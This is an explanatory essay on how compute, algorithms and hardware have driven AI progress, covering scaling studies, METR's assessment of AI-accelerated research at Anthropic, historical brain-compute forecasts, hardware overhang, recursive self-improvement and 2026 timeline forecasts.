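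The other change that matters more at scale is in how developers divide a compute budget between a larger network and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, advised putting most of any extra compute into more weights. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed, in work known as Chinchilla after their model, that weights and text should grow in step, so a developer with 100 times as much compute should use about ten times as many weights and ten times as many tokens. Following the older advice wastes little compute at the small sizes that Kaplan's group tested, but the waste increases as models grow.

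Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to a typical 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Compute saved | Share of the total, by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Growing weights and text in step | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the gain the team could reconstruct. That gain corresponds to 2.1-fold growth a year and is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study. The team suggests that better data, tokenizers or many small improvements they did not test could explain the difference, along with errors in their own exponents.

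The figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had fewer than half as many weights as AlexNet, and the fitted curves start at 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a millionth of the 2023 budget. The researchers also found almost no earlier work on how best to scale up LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. When they varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, the two changes still made up most of the gain, although the exact multipliers would change. It is also unclear which developers followed Kaplan's advice. The broad result that a few changes mattered far more than the rest, and that their value increased with scale, seems more reliable than the exact numbers.

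### Why the shares do not measure causes

The Transformer's compute saving was about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets. The increase came from larger training runs and required no further invention, but the usual calculation counts it as algorithmic progress.

Estimates of algorithmic progress can differ widely and still be correct, because they depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a developer who trains the same kind of Transformer every year, on budgets that grow at the historical rate. The developer's algorithmic efficiency improves by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but doesn't improve at all compared with an ordinary Transformer.

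By a rough calculation, this could raise compute's share of the growth from 47% to 64% without any change in the measurements. The historical budgets grew 4.1-fold a year, so a 63% gain means that efficiency rose roughly as compute to the power of 0.35. If today's methods depended on scale to the same degree, a fivefold rise in compute would by itself raise efficiency 1.75-fold. Freezing compute for a year would then remove a factor of 5 × 1.75 = 8.7 from the 30-fold growth, or 64% of it on a log scale. Nobody has shown that current methods behave this way, and Gundlach's study stops in 2023.

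The growth in compute also depended on better algorithms. If language models had still used LSTMs, the money spent on compute since 2017 would have bought much less capability, and investors would have had less reason to keep paying. AlexNet's success in 2012 had similarly persuaded companies to buy more chips. The Transformer's success, in turn, was partly due to hardware. During training, an LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next, while a Transformer can process a whole passage at once, which suits a GPU. Because each made the other more useful, it is hard to divide the credit between the GPU and the Transformer.

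If price-performance had stayed flat from 2020 to 2026 instead of improving by 49% a year, developers who spent the same money and found the same methods would have ended up with about 11 times less training compute. Because effective compute grows 30-fold a year, they would have been roughly eight months behind where they are now, or eleven months if efficiency depends on scale as in the example above. This probably understates the effect of cheaper chips, because experiments would also have cost more and some spending might not have happened. Still, the estimate suggests that six years of cheaper chips, taken alone, brought today's language models forward by about a year.

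### Anthropic's faster year

Capability growth has sped up twice since 2023, while training compute has kept to roughly the same trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. In Epoch AI's more recent figures, the best reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. Other models gained 6 points a year. METR, a nonprofit research group, tracks the length of the coding tasks that models can complete. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x year* compares METR's original doubling time for this length, seven months, with a newer one of three and a half months.

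The later speedup is at Anthropic. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, after eleven weeks with the company's internal data. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its list of evidence, which includes training compute, scores of unreleased models, records of efficiency gains and about 15 interviews with staff. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

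METR found that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence range of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. METR attributes most of the current speedup to Anthropic's heavy use of AI in its research, though with considerable uncertainty. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

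The finding about training compute is compatible with compute having contributed to progress. Suppose a company's models used to gain 8 points a year, 4 from larger training runs and 4 from better methods. If the pace doubles to 16 and compute keeps growing as before, larger runs still supply 4 points and better methods supply 12. Compute's share falls from half to a quarter, but without the larger runs the company would gain 12 points a year instead of 16.

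The public record alone gives weaker evidence of a recent speedup. Epoch AI describes the gains since September 2024 as a straight line of 14 points a year. Thezvi explains that someone looking only at released models can still argue that the rate has hardly changed apart from one jump, but that this argument fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Few outsiders can check those models. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

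METR says the true speedup could be smaller or larger than its estimate. According to uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, it could be smaller because the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could be larger because some growth rates rose again recently. METR's team would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

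Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 work on how to divide compute between model size and training text. In December 2026 he wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities, and that public estimates of training compute tend to be too high. He has access to figures that outsiders have to guess. His statement agrees with METR's finding but doesn't independently support it, since both depend on Anthropic's unpublished data.

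If outsiders overestimate every model's compute by the same factor, Kaplan's correction changes neither the growth rate nor the shares. If they overestimate recent models' compute by more, training compute has grown less than fivefold a year and algorithms account for a larger share of the progress. For example, if training compute grew fourfold a year and the total were still 30-fold, algorithmic efficiency would have grown 7.5-fold a year and would account for 59% of the progress. That would fit Kaplan's word "dominated" better than 53% does. But this percentage would only divide the total growth between compute and algorithms, so it could not show what would happen to algorithmic progress if Anthropic's compute stopped growing.

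### Compute for experiments

The decomposition counts only the operations in the final training run. Researchers try many methods that fail before they find better ones, and those trials need chips too. Gains in algorithmic efficiency therefore depend partly on hardware.

Small trials may not be enough to identify better methods. If a change saves more compute at larger scale, it will look unimportant in a test on a small network, and researchers may drop it. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that some methods may do worse than the standard one in small tests but better in large ones. A laboratory could discover this only by committing a lot of compute to an idea that had done poorly in small tests. This gives large companies an advantage in discovering methods as well as in using them.

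METR, which had an inside view of Anthropic, was less concerned about this limit. It saw no evidence that a shortage of compute for experiments or training would block further progress there in the following 12 months. METR added that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. The two positions can both be true, because a company that already has enough chips for large experiments would not notice an obstacle that stops a university.

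Staff productivity gives a hint that something other than human effort takes up much of the time. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. Overall progress was only about twice as fast. Both could be true if AI sped up 55% of the work 12-fold and left the other 45% alone:

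1 / (0.45 + 0.55 / 12) = 2.0

Waiting for experiments to finish may well explain part of the 45%. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR says the surveys are hard to interpret. Diminishing returns would also produce a gap, since twelve times as many research results wouldn't necessarily make a model improve twelve times as fast.

If AI coding agents find the next efficient method, the usual calculation will credit the gain to algorithms, even though the agents used a large amount of inference hardware to find it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. In a reply to METR reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and one of Kaplan's co-authors in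 2020, agrees that AI speeds up Anthropic's research but says it is hard to tell by how much. He also notes METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

### Compute for reasoning

Reasoning models moved part of the computing from training to inference. A model that works through a problem before answering may generate 10,000 tokens instead of 500, which takes at least 20 times as much compute. According to a 2025 estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues, reasoning improves a model as much as using ten times more compute in its initial training on text.

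Faster memory made this kind of answer more practical. An H100 running the 10-billion-weight model with one-byte weights for one user could generate at most about 335 tokens a second, or 10,000 tokens in 30 seconds. The V100 of 2017, with a memory bandwidth of 0.9 terabytes per second, would need nearly two minutes. That delay would be annoying for one question and much worse for an agent that has to reason hundreds of times in a row. A decomposition of training compute doesn't include this improvement.

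Hardware alone did not bring about the change, because an older model gains little from writing more. Developers had to train models to use the extra tokens well. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that heavier use of this training, more computing per answer and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months, just when capabilities began to rise faster. The timing therefore does not show how much each contributed to the faster progress.

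One of the four measures in that analysis, based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. If so, the extra computing at inference helps mainly on the kinds of tasks developers trained for, and the estimate of ten times the compute poorly describes its value on other tasks.

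### Memory, packaging and power

Training compute has grown fivefold a year, but the combined computing power of new chips has recently grown only 2.5-fold a year. If both trends continued, the share of new capacity used by the largest training runs would double every year. Starting from 1%, it would reach 32% after five years and exceed 100% after seven. Developers also need those chips for experiments and customers, so training runs will have to grow more slowly unless chip production speeds up. Forecasts of the consequences make different assumptions about which of these will happen.

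The shortages of high-bandwidth memory and packaging that held back AI chips in 2025 are still among the limits in 2026, along with electric power. Each new chip also needs more memory than the last. Nvidia's Rubin has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 on the H100, so memory makers would have to raise output 3.6-fold to supply as many Rubins as they once supplied H100s.

Chip supply can still rise quickly in parts of the industry. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs grew about 65% in a single quarter of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate. The combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled to the equivalent of two million H100s, because the newer chips were also more powerful. One company's growth in one quarter is weak evidence about the whole industry, especially when rivals are competing for the same memory and packaging.

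Electricity takes longer to arrange than chips. The largest data centers are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and Epoch AI estimates that a site of that size takes about two years to build. Most of the sites that will train models in 2028 must therefore already be planned or under construction. Meta's Hyperion is due to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. The largest site's computing capacity would then have grown about 2.2-fold a year since Colossus 2 in November 2026, well below the fivefold growth in training compute. Developers could make up part of the difference by training for longer or linking several sites.

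More efficient chips offset only part of the growth in training compute. By Dally's figures, the inference speed per watt of Nvidia's chips grew about 1.8-fold a year between 2012 and 2020. If training chips improved at that rate and runs stayed the same length, fivefold annual growth in compute would require 2.8 times as much power each year. The power needed for a one-gigawatt run would rise to 21 gigawatts in three years.

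Gundlach and colleagues expect such limits to slow algorithmic progress too, because many gains require larger training runs. METR's study gives some reason to doubt this, since Anthropic's research sped up without faster growth in compute. But Anthropic's compute still grew that year, and no leading developer has yet had to improve its models for long on a fixed supply of chips.

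## Forecasts of machine intelligence based on chip speed

Since the 1980s, forecasters have tried to predict when human-level AI would arrive by estimating how fast the human brain computes and when machines would reach that speed. They predicted the hardware accurately, but the software developed on a different schedule and through methods they had not expected. Newer forecasts are therefore based on the amount of computing needed for training and research.

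### How fast is a brain?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a case that superintelligence could arrive within the first third of the 21st century. He defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His upper estimate of the brain's speed multiplies rough figures for its parts:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 connections × 100 signals per second × 5 bits per signal = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

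Bostrom rounds this to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He argues that the true figure cannot be much higher, but that it might be much lower because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

The lower estimate comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who started with the retina because engineers could already imitate what it does. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second, and a robot-vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In a 1988 book, Moravec had put the figure at 10¹³.

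The two estimates differ a thousandfold because they assume different levels of detail. Bostrom's upper figure assumes that every neuron is simulated separately. Moravec's allows only 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, which is enough only if a program can replace whole groups of neurons with something simpler. Bostrom concedes that engineers might find those simpler replacements only after they had built a human-level AI. In a 2005 postscript, he adds a much higher figure from the Blue Brain project, which planned to simulate the electrical behavior of individual neurons in detail. Simulating a whole brain that way would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second.

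Bostrom turned speeds into dates by assuming that computers would double in speed every 12 to 18 months. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 did 1.5 trillion operations per second.

| Brain estimate | Doublings needed | Bostrom's dates | When a supercomputer reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6 | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16 | 2015 to 2024 | 2016 to 2018 |

IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower figure. China's Sunway TaihuLight had a theoretical peak above the higher figure in 2016, and the US supercomputer Summit exceeded that figure on a standard test in 2018. Moravec's forecast that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s also held up, by his own estimate of the brain's computing power. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a $1,599 gaming card from 2022, does more than 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second.

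### The estimates in present chips

An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s. Treating Bostrom's "operations" as FLOP gives a rough conversion, since the two are not exactly the same. The last column uses Colossus 2, a data center with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

| Estimate | Operations per second | H100s needed | Brains that Colossus 2 could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 15 million |
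| Bostrom's upper figure | 10¹⁷ | 101 | 15,000 |
| Blue Brain's level of detail | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 20,000 | 74 |

These figures cover only arithmetic speed. Bostrom expected speed to matter more than memory, because computers had always come with about one byte of memory for each operation per second. That ratio has since fallen sharply, and an H100 has one byte for every 12,000 operations per second.

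Accounting for memory greatly changes the middle row. Bostrom's figures imply 5 × 10¹⁴ connections, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 6,250 H100s. If the chips also had to read every connection 100 times a second, running one brain would take about 15,000 H100s, which would cost $390 million at $26,000 each. Colossus 2 could then run about 100 such brains instead of 15,000.

### Why running speed could not date the software

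Bostrom knew that a brain-like machine would need learning rules, a suitable starting structure and rich sensory input, as well as fast hardware.

His guesses about learning rules were mostly wrong. He wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, and that it needed a detailed error signal that most real situations do not supply. He thought Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together, might scale better, though it would need help from learning by reward. He guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them. In 2012, AlexNet used backpropagation to train a network of 650,000 units. Language models later got their error signal with little extra effort by predicting the next word of existing text.

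Bostrom was more accurate about how much structure a learning system needs at the start. He cited experiments in which one part of an animal's brain took over another's work. In one of them, the hearing area of newborn ferrets became sensitive to visual features after researchers rerouted the nerves. He concluded that a brain needs little built-in knowledge of each task. The Transformer fits that view fairly well, since much the same design can process text, pictures and sound.

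He considered sensory input easy because cameras, microphones and touch sensors already existed. But a working sensor does not supply a useful training set. The ImageNet team had to pay people to check millions of photographs, and there are still too few recordings of force and contact for training robot hands.

Bostrom also used hardware to explain why AI had stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s. He quoted Moravec's observation that AI researchers had worked for decades with computers that ran about a million instructions per second, because their budgets shrank as fast as computing became cheaper. They used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $100,000 machines in the early 1980s and personal computers costing a few thousand dollars in the 1990s. Forecasts based on chip prices alone can therefore be wrong, since falling spending can cancel the whole gain from cheaper chips. Slow hardware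 only partly explains the stagnation, because researchers in those years also lacked data and good training methods.

More fundamentally, brain estimates cover inference but leave out training. GPT-3 needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate a token, so a machine running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could in principle generate almost 300 tokens a second. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which would take the same machine 98 years. Someone who owned a "brain-equivalent" computer of that speed in 2005 could not have trained GPT-3 on it, even with full instructions.

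Forecasts of computing power therefore deserve more trust than forecasts of capability. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider growth in compute fairly easy to extrapolate because it has been steady for a decade or more, but they find it much harder to predict what capabilities that compute will produce. Bostrom was also cautious about predicting capabilities from compute, and in a 2008 postscript he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

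### Cotra's model of training compute

In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, accounted for training, which the earlier forecasts had left out. Cotra asked how many operations it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and when a developer could afford them.

Cotra's report used several biological comparisons, or "anchors". One multiplies a brain speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by the billion seconds, or 32 years, in which a person grows up and learns a profession, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. Another adds up the computation in all the nervous systems of our evolutionary ancestors, which gives about 10⁴¹ FLOP. For estimates between these two, Cotra imagined a neural network that runs about as fast as a brain, then estimated the computation needed to train it from trends in how much data larger networks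 need.

Cotra combined the anchors with forecasts of chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency, and arrived at a median date of about 2050. Two years later, she moved it to about 2040.

This approach addresses a better question than Bostrom's, but its anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, so the answer depends heavily on the weight given to each. The lowest anchor, the human-lifetime figure, has already proved insufficient for transformative AI. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 in 2022, 20 times that figure, and the model was not transformative in Cotra's sense.

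Cotra also underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. The report assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, an improvement of at most 1.4-fold a year. Later studies of language models found improvements of roughly threefold to sixfold a year. Over six years, a 1.4-fold annual improvement compounds to a factor of about 8, and a threefold one to more than 700.

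### Does idle hardware make progress more sudden?

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010) that the longer a hardware overhang builds up, the larger the effect of the method that finally uses it. Suppose a human-level program needs 10¹⁷ operations per second. If researchers had found it in 2018, the fastest supercomputer could have run about one copy. If they found it now, Colossus 2 could run 15,000 copies counting only arithmetic speed, or about 100 if each copy needed as much memory bandwidth as Bostrom estimated for the human brain.

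Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) applies the idea to language models. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, manufacturers were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games. Chip factories could switch to new designs, and huge amounts of text were available digitally. The article says the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. That seems high, because at 3.3-fold a year, a recent estimate of the growth in AI chips, capacity would have grown about 190-fold by the spring of 2026.

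This overhang consisted mostly of factories and text. Companies still had to make and install the AI chips, so it led to several years of fast growth rather than a sudden jump. An overhang of chips already installed in data centers could have a much faster effect.

A common reply is that researchers find new methods by using large amounts of compute, so they rarely leave much of it idle for long. AlexNet came only a few years after both the training images and suitable graphics cards were available. Researchers also have little reason to look for a method that needs far more compute than anyone has, and no way to test it. On this view, better hardware and better methods arrive together, and progress is fairly smooth.

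The reply is persuasive while developers are free to use their chips, but weaker if something stops them. If governments banned larger training runs for three years while total chip capacity grew 3.3-fold a year, developers would have 36 times as much computing capacity when the ban ended and could make a sudden leap. But a ban would also reduce the revenue that pays for new chips, so capacity would probably grow more slowly. The size of the overhang would also depend on whether the ban covered hardware purchases.

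### If compute grows more slowly

Forecasters who extend a past trend in capability usually assume that compute will keep growing too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates what would happen if that growth slowed. It uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR originally estimated that this horizon doubles every seven months, and the paper uses that figure.

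Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves only through experiments, which also need compute. New ideas may become harder to find, so steady progress requires ever more experiments. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, the result is simple:

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

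Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore turn a seven-month doubling time for task length into a 14-month one. Going from one-hour tasks to one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) requires 7.4 doublings, which would take 4.3 years with a seven-month doubling time and 8.6 years with a 14-month one.

To check the model, Whitfill and his co-authors compared language models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family are trained in nearly the same way and differ mainly in compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, and one slope fitted both families well. The largest models gained somewhat less than the line predicted, and the team does not consider evidence from two families decisive.

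The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending through 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. It then assumes that spending keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate and that the number of operations per dollar keeps rising at the historical pace. Under these assumptions, models complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

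The weakest assumption is that research labor does not limit progress, which excludes by design a runaway improvement driven by software alone. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version that includes human researchers, in which halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Human researchers therefore make little difference to the result, but AI researchers could make a larger difference. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent speedup. This fits poorly with a model in which all progress depends on compute, although the model counts compute for experiments as well as training.

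### Can better algorithms help without more compute?

AI systems that improve AI algorithms could keep progress accelerating even with a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this feedback would have to be. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models increase research effort, and research produces better algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating by itself if one trip around this loop returns more than it started with:

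return to research × extra research effort per capability point × capability points from better algorithms > 1

The first term is estimated at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The third is assumed to be 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The middle term must then exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point must make AI research about 15% more productive.

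The available evidence suggests a lower figure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic staff reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, compared with little or no measurable benefit when 3.7 Sonnet was released. Since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4, each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9%. Cunningham's team considers the fourfold figure very likely too high, but also thinks the gain per point is rising. Anthropic staff have since reported a twelvefold gain. Even if accurate, that gain would meet the threshold only if it came within about 16 points.

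The calculation assumes that a better algorithm is as useful as more compute. The paper's appendix shows what happens if that is wrong. In the usual model, capability equals algorithm quality A times training compute T. In an extreme alternative, algorithms help only up to the level that compute can support:

| | A = 10, T = 10 | A = 1,000, T = 10 | A = 1,000, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual model, A × T | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
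| Alternative, min(A, T) × T | 100 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Alternatively, making the algorithm 100 times better may achieve nothing until more chips arrive. Gundlach and others found that the largest savings grow with scale, which gives this possibility some support.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the same finding. Researchers may have discovered methods that suit large training runs because they expected ever larger runs. If compute stopped growing, people or AI systems might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

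One reason for caution is an experiment in which METR had coding agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept improving the program at an estimated cost of $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The experiment covered a single, heavily studied task, and the agents' progress curve came from one run.

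### AI that helps design chips

AI could also speed up its own progress by improving the hardware. Google's AlphaChip, described in *Nature* in 2021, handles one step of chip design, deciding where to put large blocks such as memories. It places the blocks one at a time, then receives a score based on the estimated length of the wires and how crowded they are. Reinforcement learning adjusts its network to get better scores. Google reported that in under six hours AlphaChip produced layouts that matched or beat those of human experts, and the company has used it for several generations of TPUs.

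Other chip designers dispute how much of an advance this was. In 2023 a group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that older optimization techniques and commercial software often did as well or better. Google replied that the group had skipped a central step, training the program on earlier chips, and had used much less compute. The critics answered that Google had not released enough of its data and code for a fair test. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the layouts work, but not that they are better than what a conventional program would have produced.

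AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and test programs, has improved production chip circuits, according to Genewein and colleagues. It also achieved a 23% speedup in a matrix-multiplication routine used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut total training time by 1%. The faster routine matters for a fast feedback loop because it works on chips that Google already owns.

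A better chip design takes many months to have an effect. Even Google's rushed first TPU took 15 months to design, manufacture and install. Manufacturing an advanced chip takes several months after the design is finished. If AI cut design work from 18 months to three, and manufacturing and installation still took six, a new generation would take nine months instead of 24.

Using AI to design hardware would make each chip better without increasing the number that factories can produce. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. AI-designed hardware could therefore add a lot to progress over several years, but it can hardly drive an intelligence explosion that takes months.

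### Forecasts made in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, changed its forecasts repeatedly within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

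Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They roughly mean AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers but no AI. The blogger Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland's own median had been about 2030. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

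The group's model accounts for hardware through effective compute. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the model sets how much effective compute automated coding requires and estimates when a company will reach that amount. To set the requirement, they prefer to take the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, subtract one, and extrapolate how fast the remainder doubles. For example, if engineers today work twice as fast with AI as without it, two doublings would make them five times as fast as without it.

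The main cause of the November change was METR's estimate of how much AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research; chips had little to do with it. The forecast therefore depends heavily on unpublished evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

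Ege Erdil, whose formula for inference speed appeared earlier and who now works at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a discussion with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10% to 20% chance of a "software-only singularity" over the next three years, in which AI systems use a fixed pool of compute ever more efficiently and progress speeds up enormously before the gains run out. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

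Others doubt such an explosion for similar reasons. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarizes technologist Ramez Naam's argument that, because of diminishing returns, faster progress will require exponentially more compute and money. Zvi's view falls between the two camps, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

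These forecasts therefore depend on new hardware to very different degrees. Kokotajlo thinks the chips that companies already have or will soon install are probably enough, and that the uncertainty is mostly about software. If Erdil is right that software alone will probably not be enough, progress will continue to depend on new chips, power and data. A chip factory started in December 2026 would probably begin production around 2029 or 2030, too late to affect whether the 2027 forecast comes true, but many new factories could open before 2040.
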